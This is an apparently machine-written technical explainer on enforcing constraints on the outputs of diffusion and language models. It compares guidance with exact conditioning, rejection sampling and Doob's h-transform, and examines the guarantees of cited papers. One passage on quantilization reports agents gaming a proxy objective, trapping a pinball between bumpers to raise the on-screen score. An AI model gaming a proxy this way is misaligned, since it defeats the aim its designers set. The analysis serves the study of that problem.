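# Guidance heuristics and exact conditioning: what guarantees that generated samples satisfy a constraint?

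## What does it mean to enforce a constraint on generated samples?

A generative model produces new data, such as images, text or candidate molecules, by drawing random samples from a probability distribution learned from examples. Users often want only some of its possible outputs, such as images without nudity, code that compiles, or molecules that a chemist could make. One way to get them is guidance, which adds a term to each step of generation that pushes the sample toward the wanted outputs. Another is exact conditioning, which samples from the model's distribution restricted to those outputs. Guidance usually takes less computation. Exact conditioning has a precise definition, which provides a standard for judging guidance and every other method.

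The base model is the model before any constraint is applied, and p is the distribution of its outputs. Here the base model is either a diffusion model or a language model.

### How the base model generates

A diffusion model learns to undo the addition of noise. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, gave a general account of how this works. Start from real data, say photographs. In a common version, a fixed rule shrinks each photograph slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, many times over:

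x_i = √(1 − β_i) · x_{i−1} + √β_i · z_i

Here z_i is fresh noise and β_i is a small number that sets how much of it enters at step i. After enough steps almost nothing of the photograph is left. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise and repeats the update

x_{i−1} = (x_i + β_i · s(x_i, i)) / √(1 − β_i) + √β_i · z_i

until it reaches x_0, the finished image. The new ingredient is s, the score: the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. At any noisy image the score points in the direction in which that density rises fastest, so each update moves the sample toward places where real photographs, noised to the same degree, tend to lie.

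The score depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so a neural network has to estimate it. In training, the network receives an image with a known amount of noise and predicts the direction back to the original. Many originals could have produced the same noisy image, so the squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average direction over all of them, and this average equals the score.

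As the steps shrink, the update turns into a stochastic differential equation, run backwards in time:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw

The functions f and g describe the noising process, w is random motion, and ∇log p_t is the score at time t. This process reproduces the data distribution if it starts from the right noise distribution and uses the exact score. A real network makes errors in estimating the score, so p only approximates the data distribution.

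A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, write as

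P(w_1 … w_n) = P(w_1) · P(w_2 | w_1) · … · P(w_n | w_1 … w_{n−1}).

Constraints are hard to enforce mainly because both kinds of model build an output in many small steps, while a constraint usually concerns the finished output. For example, whether a file of code parses may depend on a bracket that the model has not yet written. Exact methods that intervene midway therefore need the success probability h, the chance that a partly generated sample will end up satisfying the constraint.

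### Restricting a distribution and tilting it

Let S be the constraint set, the set of allowed outputs. The acceptance probability ρ is the probability that an unconstrained sample from the base model lies in S. The conditional distribution is then

p_S(x) = p(x) · 1[x in S] / ρ,

where 1[x in S] equals 1 for an allowed output and 0 for any other. The formula deletes everything outside S and scales up all that remains by the same factor, 1/ρ, so that the probabilities again sum to one. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call it the gold model and treat it as the ideal for text under a strict requirement. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, set the same target for diffusion models, where S might be, for instance, all simulated time series with high volatility.

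A tilted distribution is softer, because it multiplies p by a positive weight and renormalises. The training target in *BSO* (2026), a paper on making language models safe, has this form: the reference model's probability times exp((r − C·s)/β). Here r is a reward, s is a safety cost (not the score), C sets the weight of that cost, and β controls how strongly the whole exponent counts. Because an exponential is never zero, any output that the reference model could produce remains possible after the tilt at any finite safety cost. The reward also shifts the odds among equally safe outputs, which conditioning on S never does.

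A model with four possible outputs illustrates the difference. Suppose S contains only C and D, so ρ = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. Suppose also that the tilt gives forbidden outputs a weight of 0.25 and allowed outputs a weight of 1.

| Output | Base model | Tilted | Conditional | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (forbidden) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B (forbidden) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| C (allowed) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
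| D (allowed) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

Half of the tilted model's outputs still break the constraint. A smaller weight on forbidden outputs would reduce that share, but how small it has to be depends on ρ. With weight w, the forbidden share is (1 − ρ)w / (ρ + (1 − ρ)w). When ρ = 0.9, a weight of 0.01 brings the share down to about 0.1%. When ρ = 0.0001, the same weight leaves it at 99%, and getting it below 1% takes a weight of about one in a million. The tilted distribution approaches the conditional one as w goes to zero, but any positive w leaves some probability on forbidden outputs.

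### Rejection sampling, the exact reference method

Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample exactly from the conditional distribution. It draws an output from the base model, returns it if it lies in S, and otherwise discards it and draws again. It returns an allowed output x on the first draw with probability p(x), on the second with probability (1 − ρ)·p(x), on the third with probability (1 − ρ)²·p(x), and so on. These probabilities sum to p(x)/ρ, which is p_S(x), so the method is exact. It requires only the ability to draw from the model and a correct test of whether a finished output lies in S.

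Rejection sampling takes 1/ρ draws on average per accepted output, where ρ is the probability that a draw satisfies the constraint. That is 1.1 draws at ρ = 0.9 and 10,000 at ρ = 0.0001. The number varies considerably around its average. At ρ = 0.0001, there is still a 37% chance that none of the first 10,000 draws is accepted. For a diffusion model, as Guo and colleagues point out, each draw is a complete run from noise to data.

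Low acceptance probabilities are common in practice. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, for test files for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 samples fitted the required grammar, so a valid file would take about 250 draws on average. Kim and colleagues drew about a million samples in each of two experiments. The acceptance rate was 0.23% when the text had to contain specific strings and 0.5% when a story with a negative opening had to end well. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) put acceptance below 1% in many structured domains.

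Gleich and Schmidler (2026) observe in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* that for hard constraints the acceptance probability is typically exponentially small in high dimensions. For example, if an output has to meet a hundred independent conditions and meets each with probability 0.9, it meets all of them with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so rejection sampling needs more than 37,000 draws on average for each accepted sample. Rejection sampling is therefore the method to use when ρ is large. When ρ is small, it mainly serves to define the correct distribution, and most research on exact conditioning aims to sample from that distribution with less computation.

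### Why the conditional distribution is the target

Many distributions put all their probability on S. One reason to choose p_S is that it keeps the base model's relative odds. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences about where people first grew potatoes, a true one naming South America and a false one naming Africa. If the base model assigns the true sentence 100 times the probability of the false one and both satisfy the constraint, conditioning leaves that ratio exactly the same. p_S is the only distribution on S that preserves the ratio for every pair of allowed outputs, because these ratios determine the distribution.

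The same choice follows from asking for the smallest change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x)); it is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. Let q be any distribution that lives entirely on S. There p(x) = ρ·p_S(x), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) + log(1/ρ).

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p_S. So the conditional distribution is the member of the allowed family closest to the base model, at a distance of log(1/ρ), as Kim and colleagues prove. In the four-output example, this distance is log 5, or 1.61. The sampler that always returns D is twice as far away, at log 25.

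This distance is also the logarithm of the expected number of draws in rejection sampling. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) notes the same identity for the choice of a single token, where the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained distributions. The divergence is 0.11 at ρ = 0.9 and 9.2 at ρ = 0.0001. A constraint that the base model rarely satisfies is hard to impose because it requires a large change in the distribution, whatever the sampling method.

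For safety, the most useful property of conditioning may be that it limits how much more likely any event can become. For any set of outputs A, the conditional probability is p(A and S)/ρ, which is at most p(A)/ρ, so conditioning makes A at most 1/ρ times as likely as before. Suppose the constraint overlooks a kind of harm that the base model produces once in a million outputs. If ρ = 0.9, the conditioned model produces it at most about 1.1 times in a million. If ρ = 0.0001, the bound rises to one in a hundred, because the harmful outputs could make up a much larger share of the few outputs that satisfy the constraint.

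In AI safety, this idea is known as quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed for agents with an imperfect objective. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by a proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which amounts to conditioning on a set with ρ = q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states that this makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. As a result, if the base distribution has an average hidden loss of k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. This holds when the hidden term can only be a loss. If it can also be a gain of unlimited size, the guarantee fails, because large gains can offset large losses in the base average and conditioning may keep the losses but drop the gains.

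### What a guarantee can cover

Saying that a method "enforces" a constraint can mean several things. A support guarantee means that every output lies in S. A distributional guarantee bounds how far the sampler's output distribution is from p_S, often in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Neither guarantee ensures that S matches what people mean by safe.

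A sampler can easily produce only valid outputs without matching the conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues note that a model that generates a single valid sequence satisfies the constraint trivially. For example, a chatbot that answers every question with the same refusal never says anything harmful. The sampler in the last column of the table also generates a single valid sequence. Its total variation distance from the conditional distribution is 0.8 out of 1, and it makes D 25 times as likely as the base model does, whereas conditioning would make D only 5 times as likely. Real methods fail less crudely, but 100% valid outputs alone cannot rule out this kind of failure.

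A sampler can also be very close to the target distribution p_S and still violate the constraint. Suppose the unmodified base model satisfies the constraint with probability ρ = 0.9999. Its total variation distance from p_S is 1 − ρ = 0.0001, yet about 100 of every million outputs fall outside S. In general, a distance of ε permits a violation rate of up to ε. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a violation, so it may be acceptable for malformed database queries but not for instructions to build a weapon.

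A distributional guarantee relative to p_S is also relative to the base model, including its errors. A model can be very accurate overall but quite wrong about a rare region, so conditioning on that region can increase the error. If p differs from the true data distribution by ε in total variation, the two conditional distributions differ by at most 2ε/ρ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.002 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.0001 it is 20, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

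Whether S matches safety depends on what people intend, and no sampler can settle it. A filter that bans a list of words defines a valid S, but a text can give dangerous advice without using any of them. Where no explicit rule is adequate, developers often use a safety classifier, a learned model that judges outputs, as a proxy for S, and the classifier's mistakes then become part of the constraint. Carey's experiments illustrate the effect of a poor proxy. In one of them, a pinball video game, the proxy was the on-screen score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The designer wanted high scores without this trick. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the proxy did well on it and badly on the real aim. Quantilizers did better than those agents on the real aim, but in two of the tasks, including pinball, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation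 of the human demonstrations, which is equivalent to leaving the base model unconstrained.

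## What must a sampler know to condition exactly?

A sampler can avoid discarding samples, as rejection sampling does, by correcting each step of generation. To do this, it needs the success probability h, which is the chance that a partly generated sample will end in S if the base model finishes it. Given h, Bayes' rule determines the correction. Probabilists call this correction Doob's h-transform.

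### The correction for a language model

Suppose a language model has written a prefix and is about to choose the next token. Of all the runs that pass through this prefix, a fraction p(v | prefix) continues with token v, and a fraction h(prefix + v) of those ends in S. Conditioning keeps only the successful runs, so the probability of v becomes its share of them:

p(v | prefix, success) = p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v) / h(prefix).

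Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, derive this formula for text that must fit a grammar and give a small example. The only allowed texts are "a" and "ba". The model begins with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After an initial "a", it stops with probability 0.1; otherwise it continues and breaks the constraint. After an initial "b", it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. So h is 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b", and before the first token it is 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.064. The correct probability of beginning with "b" is 0.4 · 0.01 / 0.064 = 0.0625. Token masking would leave it at 0.4, because both letters can begin an allowed text.

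When the corrections for a whole text are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the previous step's numerator, leaving h of the finished text divided by h of the empty prefix. The numerator is 1 if the text lies in S and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is ρ. The corrected sampler therefore produces x with probability p(x) · 1[x in S] / ρ, which is exactly p_S(x), without discarding any draws.

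### The correction for a diffusion model

The same argument works for a noisy image x at time t. Among the runs that end in S, the density of noisy images is p_t(x) · h_t(x) / ρ. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constant ρ:

∇log p_t(x | S) = ∇log p_t(x) + ∇log h_t(x).

The conditioned model's score is the old score plus ∇log h. Since the generation process multiplies the score by g(t)², the sampler adds g(t)² · ∇log h to its drift, the non-random part of each step. This pushes the sample toward higher h.

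This is a guidance term with a guidance scale of 1, so guidance can be exact. A guided sampler departs from the conditional distribution when its h is wrong, its scale is not 1, or its score or numerical steps are inexact. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, make the connection explicit by treating a classifier that learns from noisy images whether the original passed a test as an estimate of h. Following the classifier's log-gradient at scale 1 would be the h-transform if the estimate and the score were exact, but their experiments use larger scales.

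They also give a formula for the correction, ∇log h. Up to a factor that depends only on the noise level, it is the mean of the allowed outcomes minus the mean of all outcomes, given the current noisy sample. Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal chance, only +1 is allowed, and the noise has standard deviation 1, which makes the factor 1. At x = 0 both outcomes are equally likely, so the mean outcome is 0 and the correction is 1 − 0 = 1. At x = −2 the base model would end at −1 about 98% of the time, so the mean outcome is −0.96 and the correction is 1.96. At x = 2 the correction is 0.04.

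The push therefore has a correct size as well as a correct direction. It is strong where success is unlikely and fades where success is nearly certain. Some guidance methods rescale it to a fixed length. To measure the effect of this, Jaiswal and Farooque generated small photographs under two constraints, one on the amount of red and one on the brightness of the upper half. They kept the direction of the push and its average size at each step, but made it the same size for every sample. With three separately trained classifiers, the share of images that met the constraint fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, from above 98% to about 81%, while a standard measure of image quality barely changed. These runs used a scale of 2, so they show the effect on constraint satisfaction, not on closeness to p_S.

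### The starting noise

A diffusion sampler must also draw its starting noise from the right distribution. In the exact result of Guo and colleagues, the starting noise y has density p_noise(y) · h(y) / ρ, which favors starting points that are more likely to lead to S. Their algorithms draw y from p_noise instead. With a perfect ∇log h, every run would still end in S, because the correction conditions each run on success from its starting point, but the samples would appear in the wrong proportions. For example, if two starting points are equally likely under p_noise and have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first should supply 90% of the samples from the pair, but it would supply only 50%.

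The error is usually much smaller than this, because a long noising process removes almost all trace of the original. Jaiswal and Farooque bound the total variation error by √(I/2) / (2ρ), where I is the mutual information between an original and its fully noised version. If I is one millionth of a nat (a unit of information), the bound is 0.0007 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.0001 it is 3.5, which is uninformative. This error doesn't arise in language models, because every text starts from the same empty prefix.

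### Why h is hard to obtain

The base model gives the probability of the next token or the direction of the next denoising step, but h is an average over every way of finishing the sample. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text that needs ten more tokens has 10^50 possible continuations. For a diffusion model, h is an integral over all remaining denoising paths. Hardness theorems show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method works for every constraint.

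The direct way to estimate h is to finish the sample many times with the base model and count the successes. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) estimates the correction from such trial runs during sampling. As Gleich and Schmidler point out, the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of denoising steps, since each step needs its own trial runs. With 100 steps and 100 trial runs at each, one sample takes about 500,000 evaluations instead of 100. Rare constraints need far more trial runs, because estimating h with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/h of them, or a million when h is 0.0001. At the start of generation h is close to ρ, so this single estimate would take more runs than the 10,000 draws that rejection sampling needs on average per accepted sample.

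### Testing the predicted clean sample

Many diffusion methods approximate h using a single predicted clean sample. The network computes this prediction from a noisy image in one evaluation, and the prediction is the mean of all the originals that could have produced that image. Diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used guidance method, applies the test to this prediction and uses the result as h, instead of averaging the test results over all those originals.

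The shortcut's value can be completely different from h. Suppose the possible outcomes are −1 and +1 with equal chance, and S contains every x with |x| above 0.5. Both outcomes are allowed, so h is 1, but the shortcut gives 0 because the mean outcome, 0, is not in S. If S instead contains every x with |x| below 0.5, h is 0 because neither outcome is allowed, but the shortcut gives 1. A safety test applied to the predicted clean sample could therefore pass even when every possible finished image would fail.

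Gleich and Schmidler show the same failure with data in eight clusters arranged in a ring. At high noise, the predicted sample lies near the centre of the ring, where there are almost no data. At moderate noise, two clusters remain plausible, and the prediction falls near the wrong one. They add that when S is rare, the mean at high noise is unlikely to lie in S, so the shortcut gives a probability of zero when the true value is close to ρ.

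Replacing the hard test with a smooth classifier supplies a usable gradient but does not remove the bias. Suppose the outcome is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and a classifier gives +1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−20x)). The classifier returns almost 1 at +1 and almost 0 at −1, so the correct average is 0.6, but at the mean, x = 0.2, it returns 0.98. Loss-guided diffusion instead tests random points from a bell curve around the prediction. In the example where both −1 and +1 are allowed, a bell curve with the correct mean and variance gives h = 0.62 instead of 1.

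The shortcut becomes accurate late in generation, when little noise remains and all plausible outcomes are nearly the same. But by then the sampler has already determined the sample's large-scale features, such as which cluster it approaches. Sequential Monte Carlo can correct some of the resulting error by reweighting particles.

### Learning h from labelled examples

The alternative is to train a network to predict h, which moves most of the computation from sampling to training. As with the score, a network trained on squared error learns an average. If its input is a partly generated sample and its target is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, its best prediction is the probability of success.

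The examples can come from noised real data or from complete runs of the base model. Jaiswal and Farooque use real data, which avoids running the model, but they note that only the model's own success probability conditions the model exactly. To measure the difference, they compared the learned probabilities with actual outcomes. For the constraint on red, with a 1,000-step sampler, the average calibration error was 0.051 on both real data and the model's own runs. With a 100-step sampler, 46.0% of unguided images met the constraint instead of 31.5%, and the error on the model's runs rose to 0.155. The correct h therefore depends on the whole sampler, including its number of steps.

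Guidance with such an estimate can still be very useful. Only 1.7% of the model's images met a stricter version of this constraint without guidance, and guidance at scale 2 raised the share to between 95.5% and 99.0%. Per satisfying image, it took less than a fiftieth as long as rejection sampling. Testing the finished images and discarding the failures would restore the support guarantee, but it would not correct the proportions among the remaining images.

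The sampler uses the gradient of h, which can be wrong even when h is accurate. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to h changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* by penalising large gradients during training, and they prove that both h and its gradient converge to the correct values. According to Jaiswal and Farooque, the proof requires every output's weight to stay above some fixed positive minimum. It therefore covers tilted distributions but not hard constraints, which give forbidden outputs a weight of zero.

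### How Guo and colleagues learn h and its gradient

Guo and colleagues treat hard constraints directly. They run the base model many times, record whether each finished sample lies in S, and train a network h_φ to predict this result from every point along the run. The network minimises the martingale loss

E ∫ (h_φ(t, Y_t) − 1[Y_T in S])² dt,

where Y_t is the sample at time t and time runs from noise at 0 to the finished output at T. The name refers to a property of the true h: along a run of the base model it is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. Training needs neither the original data nor any change to the score network. It does need successful runs, and at ρ = 0.0001 only about one run in 10,000 supplies one. The method therefore pays much of the cost of rejection sampling in advance, and this is worthwhile if users then draw many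 samples.

The simpler of the two algorithms differentiates the learned h_φ. The other trains a second network, q, with a covariation loss to estimate the gradient of h. Over a short time δ, the base model's random noise moves the sample, which changes the success probability h. If random moves to the right tend to raise h, then h slopes upward to the right. The product of the two changes, divided by g²δ, averages to the gradient of h. The network q learns this average, and the sampler uses q/h_φ as its estimate of ∇log h. Because the changes in h are computed from h_φ, errors in h_φ carry over to q.

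### What their theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.4 of the paper bounds the total variation distance between the algorithm's output and the real data conditioned on S:

distance ≤ (3/(2ρ)) · d + (3ε/(2ρ) + η) · √(T/2).

Here d is the distance between fully noised data and the ordinary starting noise. The theorem assumes that the score's root-mean-square error is at most ε at every time, that S has probability at least ρ under the data, and that the learned ∇log h is within η of the true one at every point and time. The terms divided by ρ come from the base model's errors, and conditioning on a rare set amplifies these errors.

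The theorem's printed formula needs two corrections. It omits the factor g_max, the largest value of g, although the lemma behind it gives the guidance error as η · g_max · √T / 2. It also needs an added term for the distance between the two starting distributions, because the lemma's proof assumes that the exact process and the algorithm start from the same noise, when only the exact process starts from reweighted noise.

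The assumption about η is the hardest to satisfy. Near the end of generation, ∇log h can grow without limit at the boundary of S, which makes a uniform error bound difficult to achieve. Training also controls the average error on the base model's runs, but the proof requires accuracy on the conditioned runs. Conditioning can make a region 1/ρ times as likely, so the mean squared error can grow by the same factor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in a footnote and conjecture that a sufficiently flexible network learns the function accurately everywhere.

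Even if all the assumptions hold, this guarantees only that the output distribution is close to the target, so some outputs may still fall outside S. The exact h-transform guarantees that samples lie in S, but the learned version does not.

The paper also bounds the Wasserstein-2 distance, roughly how far samples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Guo and colleagues say that this bound, unlike the one in total variation, does not scale with 1/ρ. But its constant depends on K, an assumed upper limit on the average of h^(−3/2) over conditioned runs. That average is always at least ρ^(−3/2), which is a million at ρ = 0.0001. The theorem also requires data with a single peak, and many samples can lie just outside S even when the Wasserstein distance is small.

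### What the experiments found

The simplest test used a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4, conditioned on values above 3, so ρ is about 0.16 and the score is known exactly. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the generated samples and the target was 0.069 for the martingale method and 0.044 when the covariation loss supplied the gradient. Guo and colleagues consider this a close match. It is fairly close, but the p-values, 7 × 10^(−126) and 4 × 10^(−50), rule out equality. In two dimensions, with both coordinates required to exceed 1, the covariation loss reduced the Wasserstein-2 distance from 0.345 to 0.077, which supports learning the gradient separately.

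A financial stress test was harder. The model generated 64-day return histories for four American stocks, and S required Tesla's cumulative log return over the last ten days to be below −5%. The comparison samples came from the base model's own runs that met this condition. In them, an equally weighted portfolio returned −2.21% on average over the final five days.

| Guidance scale | Martingale method | With covariation loss |
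|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01% | −0.36% |
| 2 | −0.40% | −1.13% |
| 5 | −1.34% | −3.41% |

Exact guidance would reproduce the comparison value at scale 1, but both methods fell far short of it at that scale. Guo and colleagues chose a scale of 5 for the martingale method and 2 for the other. A larger scale can compensate for guidance that is too weak, but the theorem does not cover scales above 1.

In another example, they conditioned an exponential distribution with mean 1 on values above 1. About 9% of the generated samples were still below 1, compared with 63% without conditioning. They describe this softness as more realistic than hard conditioning, but these samples violate the stated constraint. They also simulated a hospital during flu season, using a scale of about 12 to generate more frequent arrivals and longer stays. Queues were consistently shorter than under the exactly conditioned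 distributions, so a planner who wanted the exact scenario would have underestimated the strain on the hospital.

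## What distribution does guided diffusion sample from?

Guidance scales above 1, like those Guo and colleagues used, are normal in image generation. The published setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open text-to-image model, is 7.5. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) points out that practitioners pick these values by hand. At such a scale, even a sampler with perfect networks does not draw from the conditional distribution. In general it does not draw from the tilted distribution either, although guidance is usually described that way.

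### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Let c be the wanted condition, such as a class label, a prompt or membership of S. Classifier guidance uses a separate classifier trained on noisy images. At noise level t the classifier estimates p_t(c | x), the probability that the noisy image x came from an original that meets the condition. The sampler then replaces the score with

∇log p_t(x) + γ · ∇log p_t(c | x),

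where γ is the guidance scale. When c is membership of S, p_t(c | x) is the success probability h, and γ = 1 gives the h-transform.

Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier. In training, the network sometimes receives the label and sometimes a blank, so it learns both the conditional score and the unconditional one. By Bayes' rule the classifier's gradient is the difference between them, and substituting this into the formula gives

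γ · ∇log p_t(x | c) + (1 − γ) · ∇log p_t(x).

The two forms are therefore the same if the networks are perfect. The unconditional score drops out at γ = 1. Above 1, the sampler extrapolates past the conditional score, away from the unconditional one. Many papers write the scale as 1 + w, so their w is γ − 1. Reversing the sign of the guidance term gives negative guidance, which safety methods use to push samples away from a concept.

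At any single noise level, the guided score is exactly the score of a density proportional to p_t(x) · p_t(c | x)^γ. This is why people often assume that the finished samples follow the tilted distribution

p(x) · p(c | x)^γ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For a soft condition, the power favours clear examples. If a classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, the first has 1.5 times the second's weight at γ = 1 and 3.4 times at γ = 3. A hard constraint is different, because p(c | x) is then 1 inside S and 0 outside, and raising these numbers to a power changes nothing. The tilted distribution is p_S at every positive scale. So if guidance really sampled from it, the choice of scale would make no difference to a hard constraint.

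### Noising and tilting do not commute

To sample from the tilted distribution, a diffusion model needs the score of that distribution after noise is added. Guidance instead uses the score obtained by adding noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions first and then tilting them. The two scores differ because adding noise averages a density over nearby points, and the average of a product of powers is not the product of the averages raised to those powers. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, credit Du and colleagues with first observing this in 2023.

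Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, give an exactly solvable example. The base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the outputs that meet the condition have mean 0 and variance 1. At γ = 3 the target is the tilted distribution, which has variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 raises the target's variance to 1.5, and the sampler needs the score of this noised target. Guidance instead tilts the two noised distributions, which have variances 3 and 2, and this gives a variance of 1/(3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2. The guided score therefore pulls samples toward the mean too strongly. The mismatch disappears only when the noise does, and by then the samples are already too close together.

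How much too close depends on the sampler. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at each step. A deterministic sampler adds none and follows half the score, and most image generators work this way. Without guidance both produce the same distribution. With guidance they produce different ones:

| Guidance scale | Variance of tilted distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
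| γ | 2/(γ + 1) | (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) | 2^(1−γ) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

As γ grows, the stochastic sampler's variance approaches half the intended variance. (Bradley and Nakkiran write "about twice", but their formulas give half.) The deterministic sampler's variance shrinks exponentially with γ, and at γ = 7.5 it is about one twenty-first of the intended variance.

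Guidance can also get the distribution's shape wrong. In another of their examples, the data form two well-separated clusters and the condition selects one, so the tilted distribution is almost identical to that cluster. Both guided samplers produce a distribution with a shifted centre, and the deterministic sampler's is also lopsided.

The right score can be obtained for some tilts. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) considers data whose coordinates are all −1 or 1 and a tilt whose exponent is linear in x. The tilted distribution's denoiser, the function that predicts the clean sample, is then exactly the base model's denoiser evaluated at a shifted and rescaled input. The method needs no guidance term, but it needs a network trained on rescaled data, because the shifted inputs are unlike those used to train an ordinary network.

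### The predictor-corrector view

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain what the stochastic sampler does. Write s_c for the conditional score and s_u for the unconditional one. The guided score splits into

γ · s_c + (1 − γ) · s_u = ½ · s_c + ½ · [(2γ − 1) · s_c + (2 − 2γ) · s_u].

The term ½ · s_c, together with the usual rescaling of x, is one deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution, called the predictor. The bracket is a guided score with scale 2γ − 1. Combined with the fresh noise, it makes one step of Langevin dynamics, called the corrector. Langevin dynamics is a sampling method that repeatedly moves a point a little way up the gradient of a log-density and adds a little noise. If it runs long enough at one noise level, its samples follow that density.

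A guided sampler alternates between denoising and sharpening, and it sharpens toward a larger scale than the user chose. The corrector's target scale is 2γ − 1, which is 5 at γ = 3. The tilted distribution at that scale has variance 1/γ, which for large γ is about half the variance at scale γ, 2/(γ + 1). This accounts for the factor of one half in the Gaussian example. At γ = 3 the target variance is 0.333, but the sampler's final variance is slightly larger, 0.3875, because one corrector step per noise level is too few to converge.

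Bradley and Nakkiran tried the idea on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger image model. Guided sampling with 200 steps produced pictures similar to those from the matching predictor-corrector method with 100 predictor and 100 corrector steps. Extra corrector steps tended to improve image quality and also seemed to strengthen the guidance, as expected if the usual single corrector step does not converge. The equivalence holds for the stochastic sampler in the limit of small steps, but they leave the deterministic case open. Another repair, used by Feynman–Kac correctors, keeps the guided sampler but generates many samples in parallel, then weights and resamples them.

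### Two classes that do not overlap

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, analyse a case that is mathematically a hard constraint. Half of the data lie in an interval of positive numbers and half in its negative mirror image, and the condition selects the positive interval. The tilted distribution is the same at every guidance scale, yet they prove that at large scales, even with perfect scores, the deterministic sampler puts almost all its samples near the edge of the interval farthest from the other class.

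Their formula for the guided motion shows why. Compared with γ = 1, guidance adds a push proportional to

(γ − 1) · P(other class | x) · (difference between the two classes' mean originals given x).

Early on, when there is a lot of noise, the other class is still plausible, so guidance pushes the sample strongly, across the positive interval and out the far side. There the other class becomes so implausible that the push fades, and ordinary denoising draws the sample back. But the sample reaches the far edge of the interval late, when too little noise remains to move it further in.

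The theorem has very weak constants. It places samples within a fraction 32/√(ln(γ − 1)) of the far edge, which is below 1 only when the guidance scale γ exceeds 10^444. The evidence for realistic scales comes from the simulations, in which samples from a two-dimensional version concentrate farther from the other class as the scale rises.

In this idealised setting, every output at a large guidance scale can satisfy the constraint even though the distribution is badly wrong. Errors in the score can also remove the guarantee that samples stay within the data's support. For any mean squared error ε > 0, Chidambaram and colleagues construct data and score estimates within that error for which a large enough scale sends almost every sample outside the support. The scale required grows roughly like √(log log(1/ε)). Reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a trillion raises that expression by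 only about a third.

This is a worst case, since the construction puts the errors where they do the most harm. But real networks are likely to have errors in the same place. The sample detours through regions that noised training data rarely reach, so mistakes there add little to a training loss averaged over the data. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the largest guidance scale at which samples do not swing out and come back.

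### Which allowed outputs become rarer

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the deterministic sampler's output. Its density is proportional to the tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ · γ(γ − 1) · ∫ g(t)² · |∇log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇log p_t(x_t)|² dt),

where the integral runs along the path x_t that leads to the output. The factor penalises outputs whose paths pass through places where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²). The penalty works out to another exp(−x²), and their product has variance 0.25, which matches the table.

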